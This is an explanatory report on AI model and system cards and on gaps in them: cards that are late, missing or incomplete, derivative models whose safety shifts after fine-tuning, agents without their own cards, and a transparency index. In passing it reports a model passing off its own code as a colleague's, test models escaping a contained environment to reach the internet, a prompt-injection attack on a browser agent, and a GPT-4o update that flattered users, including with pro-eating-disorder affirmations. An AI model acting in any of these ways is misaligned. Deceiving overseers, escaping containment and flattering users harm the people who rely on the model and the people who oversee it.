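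There is still a good defence of the card, because critics would have had much less to quote if Anthropic had tested less or published only its benchmark scores. Simula found the result about safety research in Anthropic's own document. Anthropic also chose to disclose that technical errors had exposed a small part of the model's written reasoning to the training process, which can make that reasoning a less reliable guide to what the model is doing. No law required OpenAI to publish its GPT-4 card in 2023. California and the European Union had introduced some reporting duties by June 2026, but these did not require Anthropic to publish the exchange in which its model tried to pass off its own code as a colleague's.

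## Releases and updates without matching documents: Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o

A system card helps a reader only if it describes the model people are using. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public in late March 2025 without a card, although it was promoting the model as its most capable yet.

Google had promised to publish such documents. In July 2023, it and several other companies agreed at the White House to report on every major public release more powerful than the current state of the art (Nolan and Kahn, 2025, *Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report*). The reports were to include safety tests, important limitations and the results of attempts to make the model misbehave. Google made similar promises under a G7 code in October 2023 and at a summit in Seoul in May 2024.

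### Gemini 2.5 Pro

| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| 25 March | Google releases the first version, 03-25, as "experimental" and without a card |
| 2 April | A spokesperson tells Fortune that documentation is "forthcoming" |
| 16 April | Google publishes a six-page card |
| 6 May | Google releases a second version, 05-06 |
| 9 May | Google updates the card to cover both versions |
| 27 June | Google updates the card again |
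| 29 August | Fortune reports that 60 British lawmakers have accused Google of breaking its Seoul commitments |

Tulsee Doshi, Google's head of product for Gemini, told TechCrunch that Gemini 2.5 Pro had no model card because the release was experimental, according to All Global News' *Gemini AI Release vs. Safety Reports*. Gülen (2025), in *Experts say Gemini 2.5 safety report is too thin*, describes not publishing cards for experimental releases as Google's general policy.

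Waiting to publish a card had some merit, because Google replaced the March version of Gemini 2.5 Pro after six weeks and a card for it would soon have been outdated. But many people used the model in those weeks. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Gemini 2.5 is the New SoTA*, noted at the time that this was "a rather widespread release" for something marked experimental, and Google was also offering it to American college students.

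Google had also told Fortune that it tested the model before release. If so, it could have published the results with little extra work. Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, called the eventual card "meager". Kahn and Nolan (2025) report in *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro* that he suspected Google either had not finished testing or was holding back results until all its users had the model. Google said it was "inaccurate" to suggest that it had broken its commitments, and promised a fuller report "once per model family".

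Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) needed revising within a month. The 9 May version compares the March and May models on eleven benchmarks. The May model did better on two coding benchmarks and slightly worse on the other nine. Its score rose from 70.4% to 75.6% on LiveCodeBench, a coding test, and fell from 69.4% to 65.6% on Vibe-Eval, a test of image understanding. Some of the smaller drops may be due to chance, but a company that had chosen the March model for work with images had good reason to test again.

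For most dangerous capabilities, Google entered "N/A" for the May model and relied on the March results. It sets its alert thresholds well below the level of ability it considers dangerous. If a model stays below an alert threshold, Google assumes that any model it develops before the next regular round of tests will stay below the dangerous level. The March model had reached the alert threshold for help with cyberattacks, the only one it reached, so Google repeated part of the cybersecurity testing. The May model solved 22 of 48 challenges, one more than the March model. Relying on earlier results saves a lot of work, but it depends on abilities growing fairly smoothly, which Wei and colleagues dispute.

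In April, Google called the March model "Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview". In May, it renamed that model "Experimental (03-25)" and used "Preview" for the new one, so the two cards use the same name for different models.

By July the card had grown to 17 pages, with half a page on external tests, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025). The lawmakers still wanted to know which government agencies had tested the model and when. They also asked Google to define deployment as the moment a model becomes publicly accessible, as Nolan (2025) reports in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*. Google answered that the UK's AI Security Institute and other outside testers check its models, including Gemini 2.5.

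The lawmakers' definition would close a gap in Google's rule, which allows the public to use a model from release to retirement without Google ever publishing a card for it. Google DeepMind lists no card for Gemini 2.0 Pro on its *Model cards* page and explains in a footnote that it released the model "as an experimental model only".

### GPT-4.1 and the meaning of "frontier"

OpenAI released GPT-4.1 on 14 April 2025, two days before Google published its Gemini 2.5 Pro card. Techstrong.ai's *Lacking AI Safety Net, Some Powerful Models Come With Trust Issues* quotes an OpenAI spokesperson as saying that GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model, so there won’t be a separate system card". OpenAI's reasoning models, such as o3, did better than GPT-4.1 on many benchmarks.

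This argument would be sound if GPT-4.1 were also weaker than every model OpenAI had already documented, but OpenAI advertised it as more capable than GPT-4o. Tests of GPT-4o had found some risks below the level that would have blocked its release, and Kahn and Nolan point out that nobody outside OpenAI could tell whether GPT-4.1 had crossed that level. Some safety scores appeared when OpenAI later added the model to ChatGPT. VentureBeat's *OpenAI brings GPT-4.1 and 4.1 mini to ChatGPT* reports that it scored 0.96 on prompts people had written to get around its safeguards, but only 0.23 on StrongReject, an academic test of the same kind of resistance. These scores measure how easily someone could misuse the model, not how much harm it could help them do.

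### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI launched GPT-4o in May 2024 and kept changing it under the same name. On 24 and 25 April 2025, it released a new version to ChatGPT, which about 500 million people were using each week. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. DeepLearning.AI's *The User Is Always… a Genius!* describes an exchange in which a user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations celebrating hunger, which ChatGPT supplied.

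By Sunday 27 April OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's system prompt that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". Willison (2025), a software developer, found that post "relatively thin" but welcomed the longer one OpenAI published on 2 May, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

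OpenAI updates a model partly by reinforcement learning, using several reward signals to score the model's answers. For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also changed how the model used memory and how recent its data were. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

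Harmless changes can add up. Suppose a user asks about a poor business plan, and the main signal scores a candid answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6. Suppose also that a signal for user approval scores the candid answer 0.3 and the flattering one 0.9.

| Weight on user approval | Candid answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| 15% | 0.725 | 0.645 |
| 30% | 0.65 | 0.69 |

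If two separate changes each shift 15% of the weight towards approval, training still favours candour with either change alone but favours flattery with both.

The new version generally did well on OpenAI's prepared tests. In an A/B test, OpenAI also gave it to a small number of users and compared their reactions with everyone else's. These users seemed to like it, but this was weak evidence of quality. People often enjoy flattery, so the A/B test tended to reward the same fault as the new training signal.

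Some of OpenAI's expert testers had noticed that the model "felt" slightly off, though they were more worried about its tone and style than about sycophancy. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process, though its staff had discussed the risk for some time. It chose to rely on the favourable numbers over the testers' impressions, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

### Why GPT-4o's system card could not have warned anyone

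OpenAI publishes system cards for "big new launches" and expected this GPT-4o update to be fairly subtle, so the existing card described an older version of the model. OpenAI did not announce the update in advance and admitted that its release notes contained too little about the changes.

An up-to-date card would probably not have helped either. The safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with malicious users, whereas flattery harms people who use the model in good faith. OpenAI could truthfully have reported good test results and satisfied users in a new card on 25 April.

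The new reward signal and the testers' unease would have been more useful for outsiders to know about. Anyone who knew that OpenAI was training the model on users' approval might have looked for flattery. In their checklist for biological tests, McCaslin and colleagues ask developers to report notable disagreement about what results mean, and the same rule would have been valuable here.

Afterwards, OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy, treat personality and honesty problems as grounds for blocking a release, and let some volunteers try new versions early. It also promised to announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations, as it did for major launches. These notices would have let readers follow changes between system cards.

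### Late and incomplete cards in 2026

Developers now document many smaller changes. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* include an entry from 22 January 2026 on a new system prompt that gave GPT-5.2 Instant a more conversational personality. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page lists addenda to existing system cards, including one for GPT-6.1 Terra and one for an update to GPT-6 Luna on 29 October 2026. Google published a separate model card for each of Gemini 3.6, 3.7 and 3.8 Flash.

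Some developers have also continued to omit system cards entirely. xAI released Grok 4 without one in July 2025, as Nolan (2025) reported. According to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026), the research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese developers released between 2021 and mid-September 2026. It found safety results for only 31, nine of which had them at or before launch. The companies may have run tests privately. Since nearly all of the most popular open-weight models have some kind of card, many developers must be publishing cards without safety results.

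Sometimes a card exists but does not cover the strongest configuration. OpenAI released GPT-5.4 Thinking and GPT-5.4 Pro on 5 March 2026 with a card for Thinking only. Mahajan and a co-author criticised this in *The current SOTA model was released without safety evals* (2026). They added a correction after readers pointed out that Pro is probably the same model with more computation per answer. For GPT-5, OpenAI had said that the ordinary model's safety results were "strong proxies" for the Pro version's. OpenAI repeated only the biological tests on Pro, because the model was close to a risk threshold.

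That is reasonable for a model far below any threshold. Extra computation matters more near a threshold because it can raise a model's scores considerably, as it did for PaLM. OpenAI has since given at least some information about a Pro version. In April it updated its GPT-5.5 card with details of the safeguards for GPT-5.5 Pro in the API, according to ConductAtlas, which tracks changes to such documents.

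A dispute from September concerns entries missing from cards that came out on time. California requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* sets out risk tiers for cyber offence, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control, and commits the company to assigning each new model a tier in every category. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, found no tiers in the cards for GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra, as Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*.

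OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied. It had assessed the models under its older Preparedness Framework, which it called the foundation of its approach. According to the Midas Project, that framework does not cover loss of control, so the older results cannot fill that gap. The tiers were still missing in mid-September. OpenAI had revised the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on 9 September, six days after publishing it, but the revisions clarified how it tests the model's alignment and what the tests cannot show.

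### Models in use before any public card

Companies use new models internally before releasing them, but normally publish a system card only at release. Anthropic's card for Mythos 5, for example, described mistakes that a nearly final version had made while helping staff, but outsiders read about them only after that work was done.

Models can affect outsiders in the meantime. Forlini reports that in July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models under test had broken out of a contained environment and exploited security weaknesses to reach the internet. On 1 September, two days before Astra's release, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that the model could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without step-by-step human guidance. OpenAI had warned in an earlier post that Astra might reach this level. These posts gave the public some notice, but OpenAI chose what to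 include and when to publish.

A company could publish a short notice when its staff start using a new model, listing the date, the tests completed and the limits on what the model can access. The notice would not have to reveal anything about training. It would tell competitors that a new model was ready, so companies may prefer to give it to a government institute in confidence. The institute could then ask questions before release, though the public would learn nothing until later.

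### What it would cost to keep cards current

Change logs are the easiest remedy, because the developer already knows what it changed and needs hours at most to write it down. Readers, however, have trouble picking out the changes that matter. ConductAtlas rated one revision to an OpenAI card as low severity because it only replaced some links, whereas the Astra revisions of 9 September affected how much confidence a reader should have in the results. A log should therefore mark the entries that change a result or its interpretation.

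Fixed version names are also easy to assign. Google's API used names such as "gemini-2.5-pro-preview-05-06", which let a developer match a model to the right column of the card. Keeping old versions available is harder, because each one needs computers to run on. If an old version is withdrawn, a deployer that has tested it may have to move to another. In *Gemini 2.5 Pro's stable release doesn't feel like a finished product*, a developer complains of having to rework prompts as the model changed from March to May to June.

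Repeating the tests for each new version takes the most work. Google DeepMind's page dates the cards for Gemini 3.6, 3.7 and 3.8 Flash to 21 July, 13 August and 2 September 2026, 23 and 20 days apart. If a full round of expert testing took four weeks, Google would have replaced each of the first two versions before its results were ready. Developers can rerun automated tests much faster, so it makes sense to run those on every version and reserve expert testing for large jumps in ability or models near a threshold.

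Google's method of carrying test results forward from one model version to the next suits dangerous abilities better than behaviour. The GPT-4o update made the model harmful to some users within a day, without greatly increasing its abilities. Developers should therefore repeat tests for flattery, dishonesty and recklessness with every update, however small.

Some problems will appear only in use. OpenAI recognised GPT-4o's flattery after two days of monitoring how people used the new version and reading their feedback. A developer that adds such findings to the card can warn later customers about faults its tests were not designed to find.

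## Products built on someone else's model: Hugging Face derivatives and AI agents

Even an up-to-date model card describes only the developer's own release, and many people use the model in some other form. A company may have trained it further on medical questions, or connected it to a web browser and a customer's credit card. Users of the finished product need to know what changed after the original developer wrote the card, and whether anyone tested the result.

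Much of this reuse happens on Hugging Face, where anyone can download an open-weight model, alter it and upload the new version, called a derivative model. The derivative gets its own page, and whoever uploaded it decides what to write there.

### What the cards contained in 2022

*What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024) analysed the models on Hugging Face as of 1 October 2022. Of the 74,970 models, 32,111 (about 43%) had a card, and these accounted for 90.5% of downloads. The researchers used software to detect which of the usual sections each card contained.

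| Section | All cards | Cards of the 100 most-downloaded models |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 74.3% | 81% |
| Limitations | 17.4% | 39% |
| Evaluation | 15.4% | 47% |
| Citation | 14.4% | 67% |
| Environmental impact | 2.0% | 9% |

Developers usually described how they trained a model but not how well it worked. When they reported test results, they tended to give one average for the whole test set instead of the separate results for each group that Mitchell and colleagues had asked for. Only 8.1% of the sections on uses covered misuse or unsuitable uses.

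The 100 most popular models had cards averaging 521 words, compared with 191 for all cards. To test whether better cards attract users, a Hugging Face employee on the research team wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models that had little or no documentation. Each card took about 40 minutes. The team compared the models' downloads in the three weeks before and after the cards were added with those of 92 similar models whose pages it left unchanged.

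The employee uploaded the cards in two batches, a week apart. Weekly downloads rose by 29% for the 16 models in the second batch (95% confidence interval 10.6% to 47.5%). For the 26 models in the first batch they rose by 2.2%, no more than for the comparison models. Liang and colleagues suggest that the Thanksgiving holiday may have hidden an effect in the first batch, but the holiday, on 24 November, fell within three weeks of both uploads and should have affected the comparison models too. Since the larger batch showed no effect, the trial is weak evidence that cards attract users. A rise in downloads also would not show that people had picked more suitable models.

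### The 500 most-downloaded models in 2026

Chae and colleagues found a card for nearly all of the 500 most-downloaded open-weight models on Hugging Face in January 2026. They also counted licences, safety fields and use policies.

| What the researchers looked for | Models | Share |
|---|---|---|
| A card in any form | 498 | 99.6% |
| An explicit licence | 425 | 85.0% |
| Safety-specific fields | 376 | 75.2% |
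| An acceptable use policy | 106 | 21.2% |

The first figure is less impressive than it looks. *Aspirations and Practice of Model Documentation* (2022) points out that Hugging Face displays any model's README, the text file that introduces a software project, under the label "Model Card".

An acceptable use policy lists what people may not do with a model. Chae and colleagues did not count Alibaba's policy for its Qwen models, because neither the cards nor the licences mention it. Qwen models made up 19.2% of the sample, so including them would have raised the share of models with a policy from 21.2% to about 40%. The stricter count is more useful, since someone who reads only the card would not learn that the policy exists. Most Qwen models have the Apache 2.0 licence, which does not restrict how people use them, so the licence does not back the policy, just as CLIP's licence does not back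 OpenAI's advice against deploying it.

To measure safety content, the researchers took twelve risk categories from a framework by NIST, the American standards institute, and searched the cards for related keywords. They found information-security terms in 288 cards, terms for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers in 256, and terms for harmful bias in 183.

Many of the keywords are too common to show anything about safety. The word "capabilities" matches the lists for both of the top two categories, so a card that advertises "strong coding capabilities" counts towards each, which may be why those categories came first. An instruction to set up a Python environment also counts as a mention of environmental impact.

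Gao, Zahedi and colleagues (2024), in *Documenting Ethical Considerations in Open Source AI Models*, measured how often such searches go wrong. They read 243 Hugging Face cards that their own ethics keywords had flagged and found nothing relevant in 88 of them (36%). Most of the errors came from "private", as in a private dataset, and "disclaimer", which often introduced a note that Hugging Face's staff had written the card for someone else's model. The researchers also found identical passages on ethics in many cards, and a keyword count cannot distinguish copied passages from original ones.

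Documentation can contain a relevant keyword and still be poor. One developer might write that a model "may generate harmful content", and another that it complied with 40 of 500 harmful requests. Both sentences contain the word "harmful", but only the second helps a company decide whether to use the model.

Mamirov, Azmain and Wang (2025), in *AI Transparency Atlas*, graded 100 Hugging Face model cards on whether they covered each topic in detail, only mentioned it or omitted it. More than 90% included the model's architecture. About 65% addressed safety evaluation, often superficially. Information about usage appeared under 97 different headings, which makes cards hard to compare.

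Reading only the card can also make a developer seem less open than it is. *ES-Trace* (Xu, Wang and Tan, 2026) scored 26 code-writing models on what their developers disclosed about matters such as consent, wages and energy use. The average score was 1.77 out of 5 from the cards alone, and 2.82 when the researchers followed references to papers and other documents.

Chae and colleagues found that a model's popularity did not predict how many safety keywords its card contained, with downloads explaining less than 1% of the variation. The developer's identity mattered more. Cards from Meta and Google contained many keywords, while those for Qwen contained few. Liang and colleagues found that popular models had longer cards, but the two findings are compatible because Liang's study compared the top 100 models with the whole platform, including thousands of obscure uploads. Within the top 500,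 developers apparently gain few users by writing more about safety, so customers' choices alone are unlikely to improve the cards.

### Why the original card stops being accurate

A model learns to refuse harmful requests during training, and more training can weaken those refusals. Training a model to write better code, for example, rewards it for good code but not for continuing to refuse. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) describes earlier experiments in which Llama-2-7b-Chat gave more harmful answers after training on ordinary instructions. Training on school maths problems also weakened its safeguards. According to *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026), as few as 100 harmless examples can severely degrade a model's safety. Screening these examples for toxic content does not help because they contain none.

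Han and Takahashi (2026), in *Safety Direction Adapter*, measured the problem in already-published models by comparing members of one small Llama family with Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, the version Meta had trained to follow instructions and refuse harmful ones. Their safety score combines results on five sets of harmful requests and attacks, with higher scores meaning safer models.

| Model | Change in safety score (points) | Change in knowledge and reasoning score (points) |
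|---|---|---|
| Instruct-v2-FC, for calling software functions | −5.65 | −11.99 |
| code-instruct, for programming | −3.05 | −12.37 |
| Abliterated, altered to remove refusals | −1.92 | −1.88 |
| APIGen-FC-v0.1, for calling software functions | −1.09 | −8.74 |
| Vikhr-Instruct, for following instructions | +6.19 | −5.38 |

Instruct-v2-FC was adapted for function calling, which is unrelated to harmful requests, but it lost 5.65 points on safety and about twice as much on knowledge and reasoning. If its developer had copied the test results from Meta's card, they would have overstated the model's performance in both areas. A derivative can also be safer than the original, as Vikhr-Instruct was. Small differences deserve caution, since the version altered to remove refusals lost fewer safety points than the one for programming. The developers also used different methods, and Han and Takahashi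 did not attribute the changes to any single cause.

*SafeTune* (2026) describes a more controlled comparison, in which researchers used the same method to train models on harmless data in 16 combinations of model and subject. Safety often changed, but the change depended on both the model and the subject, so a reader who knows only that a model was trained on legal text cannot predict the effect. In *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026), medical training made UltraMedical safer but Meditron3, OpenBioLLM and Aloe less safe. A hospital therefore needs test results for the exact version it plans to use, but these may be hard to locate because, as Xu and colleagues found, documents can be attached to the wrong model or version.

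A derivative's developer can easily name the model whose weights it started from. Other influences are harder to trace. A developer can use another company's model to generate training examples, to provide answers for a new model to imitate, or to grade the new model's answers. Chae and colleagues report that developers rarely disclose these influences in any standard way. A deployer then cannot tell where a model's mistakes or its style of refusing came from. If a widely imitated model is unreliable about drug doses, every model trained on its answers might have the same fault, and a clinic that used two of them to check each other would gain little.

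### A proposed safety card

Chae and colleagues propose a separate safety card for open-weight models, alongside a use policy and licence consistent with it. They want developers to record where a model came from, but would make benchmark scores optional.

The developer first lists the model's intended and unsuitable uses and the tools it can access. A section on heritage covers the base model and its version, any merging, and every other model that influenced the training, with the share of the data each supplied. In the next section, on alignment (the training meant to make a model behave as its developer intends), the developer records whether people or another AI provided the feedback, and how much of the AI's feedback people checked.

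For observed behaviour, the developer reports how the model responds to harmful requests when a user makes them directly, rephrases them, presents them as fiction or builds up to them over several turns. The developer also reports the size of the test set, how the answers were graded, any known failures and what remains untested.

The notice near the end, which matters most for derivatives, limits the card's results to one release. It requires anyone who alters the model to update or replace the card, say which parts still hold, and repeat the safety tests after significant changes. They may refer to the original card but not copy it word for word.

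Such a card would be much more informative than a copied one, but the template is several pages long and many derivatives are the work of one person with no budget for testing. The proposal accepts a spot-check of the main risks as a minimum. Chae and colleagues also suggest that platforms carry heritage information forward automatically, which would not depend on each uploader's diligence. Imitation is harder to uncover because some AI companies forbid customers to train competing models on their outputs, which gives a developer that has done so a reason to tick "unknown".

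### Agents with no card of their own

An AI agent is a product in which a model plans and carries out tasks with tools, such as a browser or a company's customer database. Even if the builder doesn't change the model, the model's card describes only part of the product.

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compiles public information on 30 prominent agents as of 31 December 2025. Only four had their own system cards: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. All four came from companies that also develop the underlying models. The researchers found no internal safety results for 25 of the agents and no information about outside testing for 23.

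The index has eight safety fields for each agent, and 135 of the 240 entries were blank. The University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* reports the highest rate for browser agents, with 64% of safety fields unreported. The paper's figure for browser agents is 60% (24 of 40 entries), slightly below the 66% for business agents. The index has only five browser agents, so one or two entries could account for the gap between the two browser figures. A blank means the researchers found nothing public, so a company may have run tests without publishing them. Developers had four weeks to correct their entries, but only four of the 30 responded with substantive comments.

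Perplexity's browser agent, Comet, works on its own once a user gives it a task. Staufer and colleagues found no safety evaluation or outside testing of Comet. In 2025, security researchers discovered that text on a malicious web page could make Comet carry out commands, an attack called prompt injection. A chatbot that cannot open web pages is not exposed to this attack, so testing the model in a chat window would miss it.

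Responsibility is more divided for HubSpot's Breeze, which runs on OpenAI's models and lets businesses assemble agents from templates. HubSpot cannot anticipate everything its customers will do with the agents, and the customers cannot inspect the model. OpenAI, HubSpot and the customer could each document their own part honestly without anyone testing how the parts work together.

### Whether safety belongs to the model or the product

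These cases support Narayanan and Kapoor's argument that safety depends on context as well as the model. A charity can use a model that writes persuasive appeals for money, but so can a fraudster who claims to be a charity. Training the model to refuse such requests would hinder the fraudster but also deny the charity legitimate help. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that defences against misuse belong mainly outside the model, in places such as email filters, where more of the context is visible.

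The risk of accidents also depends on the product. If a model takes the right action 99% of the time, a chatbot that answers a single question will go wrong about once in 100 uses. An agent that needs 50 correct actions in a row will finish without a mistake only 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61%, of the time, if its errors are independent and nobody corrects them. The same 99% in a model card can therefore mean a low risk for the chatbot but a high one for the agent. Permissions matter too, because a booking agent that can pay without asking can waste the user's money as well as their time.

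The reply to their essay defends some safety measures at the level of the model. Its argument is strongest for abilities that every product built on the model starts with, such as finding unknown software flaws or helping to design a pathogen. A company can put filters around a model, as Anthropic did with Fable 5, but anyone who downloads an open-weight model can leave them out. Few deployers have the expertise to test for such dangers, so it makes sense for the developer to test once for all of them.

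The agent index contains evidence for both positions. Staufer and colleagues argue that safety-critical behaviour comes from an agent's planning, tools, memory and policies, and warn that documents that cover only the model may give buyers false assurance. But almost all the agents rely on GPT, Claude or Gemini models, so evaluators can learn something about many products by testing a few models. The University of Cambridge quotes Staufer as warning that a safety regression in one model "could cascade across hundreds of AI agents".

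A deployer therefore needs both kinds of document. It can learn about the model's dangerous abilities and known weaknesses from the developer's card, and European law now requires some developers to give such information to companies that build on their models. The deployer must also test its own product with the tools, permissions and instructions that customers will get. It should name the exact model version, because an update like the one that made GPT-4o flatter its users could change an agent's behavior even if the agent's builder had changed nothing.

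### Cards written by AI

Hugging Face and similar platforms host more than two million models and datasets, according to *MetaGAI* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026). Cards took 40 minutes each in the 2022 trial. At that rate, one person would need about 670 years of full-time work to document two million. *MetaGAI* tested whether language models could write the cards instead.

They assembled 2,541 sets of documents, each linking a research paper to its code and its Hugging Face page. Language models drafted a reference card from each full set, and another model checked and merged the drafts. The researchers then asked ten models to write cards from the papers alone. The best, Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct, seldom invented facts, and a panel of AI judges gave its model cards an average score of 4.55 out of 5. It still left out 21% of the fields in the reference cards, and access to the code and web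 pages hardly helped. This model had selected the evidence for the reference cards, which may have given it an advantage.

On average, the ten models filled in more than 70% of the fields on model details and performance, but fewer than half of those on ethics and maintenance, which the papers barely covered. Automation can therefore fix inconsistent headings and recover facts that a developer has published elsewhere. For example, Xu and colleagues found emissions data in technical papers, although the emissions field was missing from all 26 Hugging Face cards. But automation cannot supply results for tests that nobody ran. Zhang and colleagues recommend treating the generated cards as drafts that need human oversight.

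Gebru and colleagues' objection to automating datasheets also applies to these cards, because a card generated from a finished paper comes too late to change the developer's plans. A developer who has to write down whom a model might harm may realise that she forgot to test it on one of those groups. If software writes a plausible answer for her, she may never consider the question.

Some fields require no such reflection. Training tools had automatically written about 85% of the environmental-impact sections that Liang and colleagues found in 2022. Readers can also benefit from cards the developer did not help write, such as the 42 by the Hugging Face employee. Software could sensibly fill in what it can measure or copy, leaving intended uses, untested groups and likely harms to the developer. But a developer can also write a card by hand without thinking about it. Gao and colleagues found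 identical ethics passages in the cards of models that were popular in December 2023, and a developer willing to paste in such a passage will probably approve a generated one just as readily.

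## The Foundation Model Transparency Index

Developers may describe a model in technical papers, usage policies and change logs as well as in its model card, so someone who reads only the card can miss a lot, as Xu and colleagues found with code-writing models. The Foundation Model Transparency Index therefore scores companies on everything they have made public about their leading model. Its researchers, most of them at Stanford University, look for 100 pieces of information and award one point for each one they find.

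The index launched in October 2023, with new editions in May 2024 and December 2025. The December 2025 edition appears to be the latest. Stanford HAI's *Introducing The Foundation Model Transparency Index* reports that Rishi Bommasani, one of the index's leaders, hoped at the launch that seeing competitors' scores would motivate companies to disclose more.

### How a company gets its score

The 100 pieces of information, which the researchers call indicators, fall into three groups. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) lists all 100.

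| Group | Indicators | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Upstream (what went into the model) | 34 | Sources of training data, pay of data workers, computing power, energy, cost |
| Model | 30 | Size and design, test results, risks, safeguards, change log |
| Downstream (distribution and use) | 36 | Amount of use, main customers, misuse incidents, usage policy |

In 2023 the team searched for public information itself. Since 2024 it has asked companies to address every indicator in a standard report. Members of the team had proposed this format in *Foundation Model Transparency Reports* (2024) and modelled it on the reports that social media companies publish about their moderation. Companies can disclose information in the report that they had never published.

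For the 2025 edition, the team contacted 23 companies, and seven wrote reports. The team wrote reports for six more that it considered too important to leave out, using public documents and an AI agent that searched for information the researchers had missed. It did not score the other ten. Apple, Microsoft and Nvidia were among those that declined. One company said it was too busy, and another thought this kind of transparency didn't suit a firm that sells to businesses.

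Two researchers scored each answer separately. They agreed on 89.4% of the 1,300 scores and settled the rest by discussion. Each company then saw its provisional scores and could correct or add to its answers. On average, companies changed about 19 answers and gained nearly ten points, almost the gap between Anthropic and OpenAI in the final ranking. A score therefore partly reflects how much time a company's staff spent on the exercise.

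### Three indicators from question to score

One indicator on training data asks for the five largest public datasets that went into the model. In Stanford CRFM's *IBM Transparency Report*, IBM named FineWeb, DCLM-Baseline, StarCoderdata, Github Clean and some datasets it had collected from the web itself, and got the point. OpenAI disclosed nothing and got no point, according to Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report*. For a related indicator on how a company acquires data, OpenAI supplied a sentence from its o3 system card that mentioned public information from the internet, partners' data, and material from users and trainers. The scorers gave it zero because it did not state the exact methods. IBM's list still provides much less information than a datasheet such as EleutherAI's, which describes all 22 components of the Pile.

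One usage indicator covers how many queries a month the model receives through each of its five main distribution channels. IBM replied that it had no data on how outside customers use its Granite models. Its own terms bar it from seeing their use even on watsonx.ai, a service it owns and operates. The scorers wrote "Disclosure about no usage data suffices" and awarded the point. IBM gave no usage figures and earned four of the five points for usage data.

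To get the point for overlap between training and test data, which causes contamination, a developer has to report how much of each benchmark also appears in the training data. IBM said that it had not measured the overlap for Granite 3, and got zero. No other company got the point either, so this information is missing for every flagship model in the index.

IBM therefore earned points for a frank "no" on usage but not on overlap. In 2025, Wan and colleagues made allowances for information that a company would have to get from someone else, such as the energy use of a rented data centre. That is a sensible reason to treat IBM's two answers differently, since IBM has its own training data and could have measured the overlap.

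### Results

The average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to about 41 in 2025. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024) used the same 100 indicators as the first edition, so changes to the questions cannot explain the rise. Much of it came from the new reports, in which companies released information on an average of 16.6 indicators for the first time. Some of these disclosures were modest. Several companies, for example, gained points by stating that they had not used human workers to create training data.

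| Company | 2025 score | Change from 2024 | Who wrote the 2025 report |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 95 | +31 | Company |
| Writer | 72 | +16 | Company |
| AI21 Labs | 66 | Down by less than 10 | Company |
| Anthropic | 46 | −5 | Index team |
| Google | 41 | −6 | Company |
| Amazon | 39 | −2 | Company |
| OpenAI | 35 | −14 | Company |
| DeepSeek | 32 | New | Index team |
| Meta | 31 | −29 | Company |
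| Alibaba | 26 | New | Index team |
| Mistral | 18 | −37 | Index team |
| Midjourney | 14 | New | Index team |
| xAI | 14 | New | Index team |

IBM got all 34 upstream points, while Midjourney and Mistral got none. Wan and colleagues conclude that disclosure depends largely on each company's choices, since lawsuits and competition affect all the companies. IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs mainly sell to other businesses, which take on some of a model's risks when they build on it and so have reason to ask questions. IBM may also have had less to protect, since by its own estimate its Granite 3 8B model cost $10 million to build, a small fraction of what a leading model costs.

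Companies disclosed most about matters that customers or lawyers require, and least about training data and what happens after release.

| Topic | Average share of points, 2025 |
|---|---|
| Safeguards for deployers and users | 75% |
| Release process | 69% |
| Acceptable use policy | 69% |
| Monitoring after release | 43% |
| Capabilities | 40% |
| Risks | 32% |
| How the company acquired its data | 31% |
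| Impact, including who uses the model | 29% |
| Computing power | 26% |
| Usage data | 25% |
| Size and make-up of the training data | 15% |

Ten of the 13 companies disclosed none of the main facts about the environmental impact of training. Twelve published results from tests of their model's capabilities, but only AI21 Labs and IBM gave enough code and prompts for outsiders to repeat the tests. Only four published risk results at release. Google was not one of them, and it had released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card.

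Six companies, including Google and OpenAI, got no points for information about the model itself, such as its size and design. Many developers that withhold these facts still publish a model card or technical report, which Wan and colleagues see as a sign that such documents are inadequate. Mitchell and colleagues listed model details first among their nine fields, though a customer can often manage without a parameter count if the tests are good.

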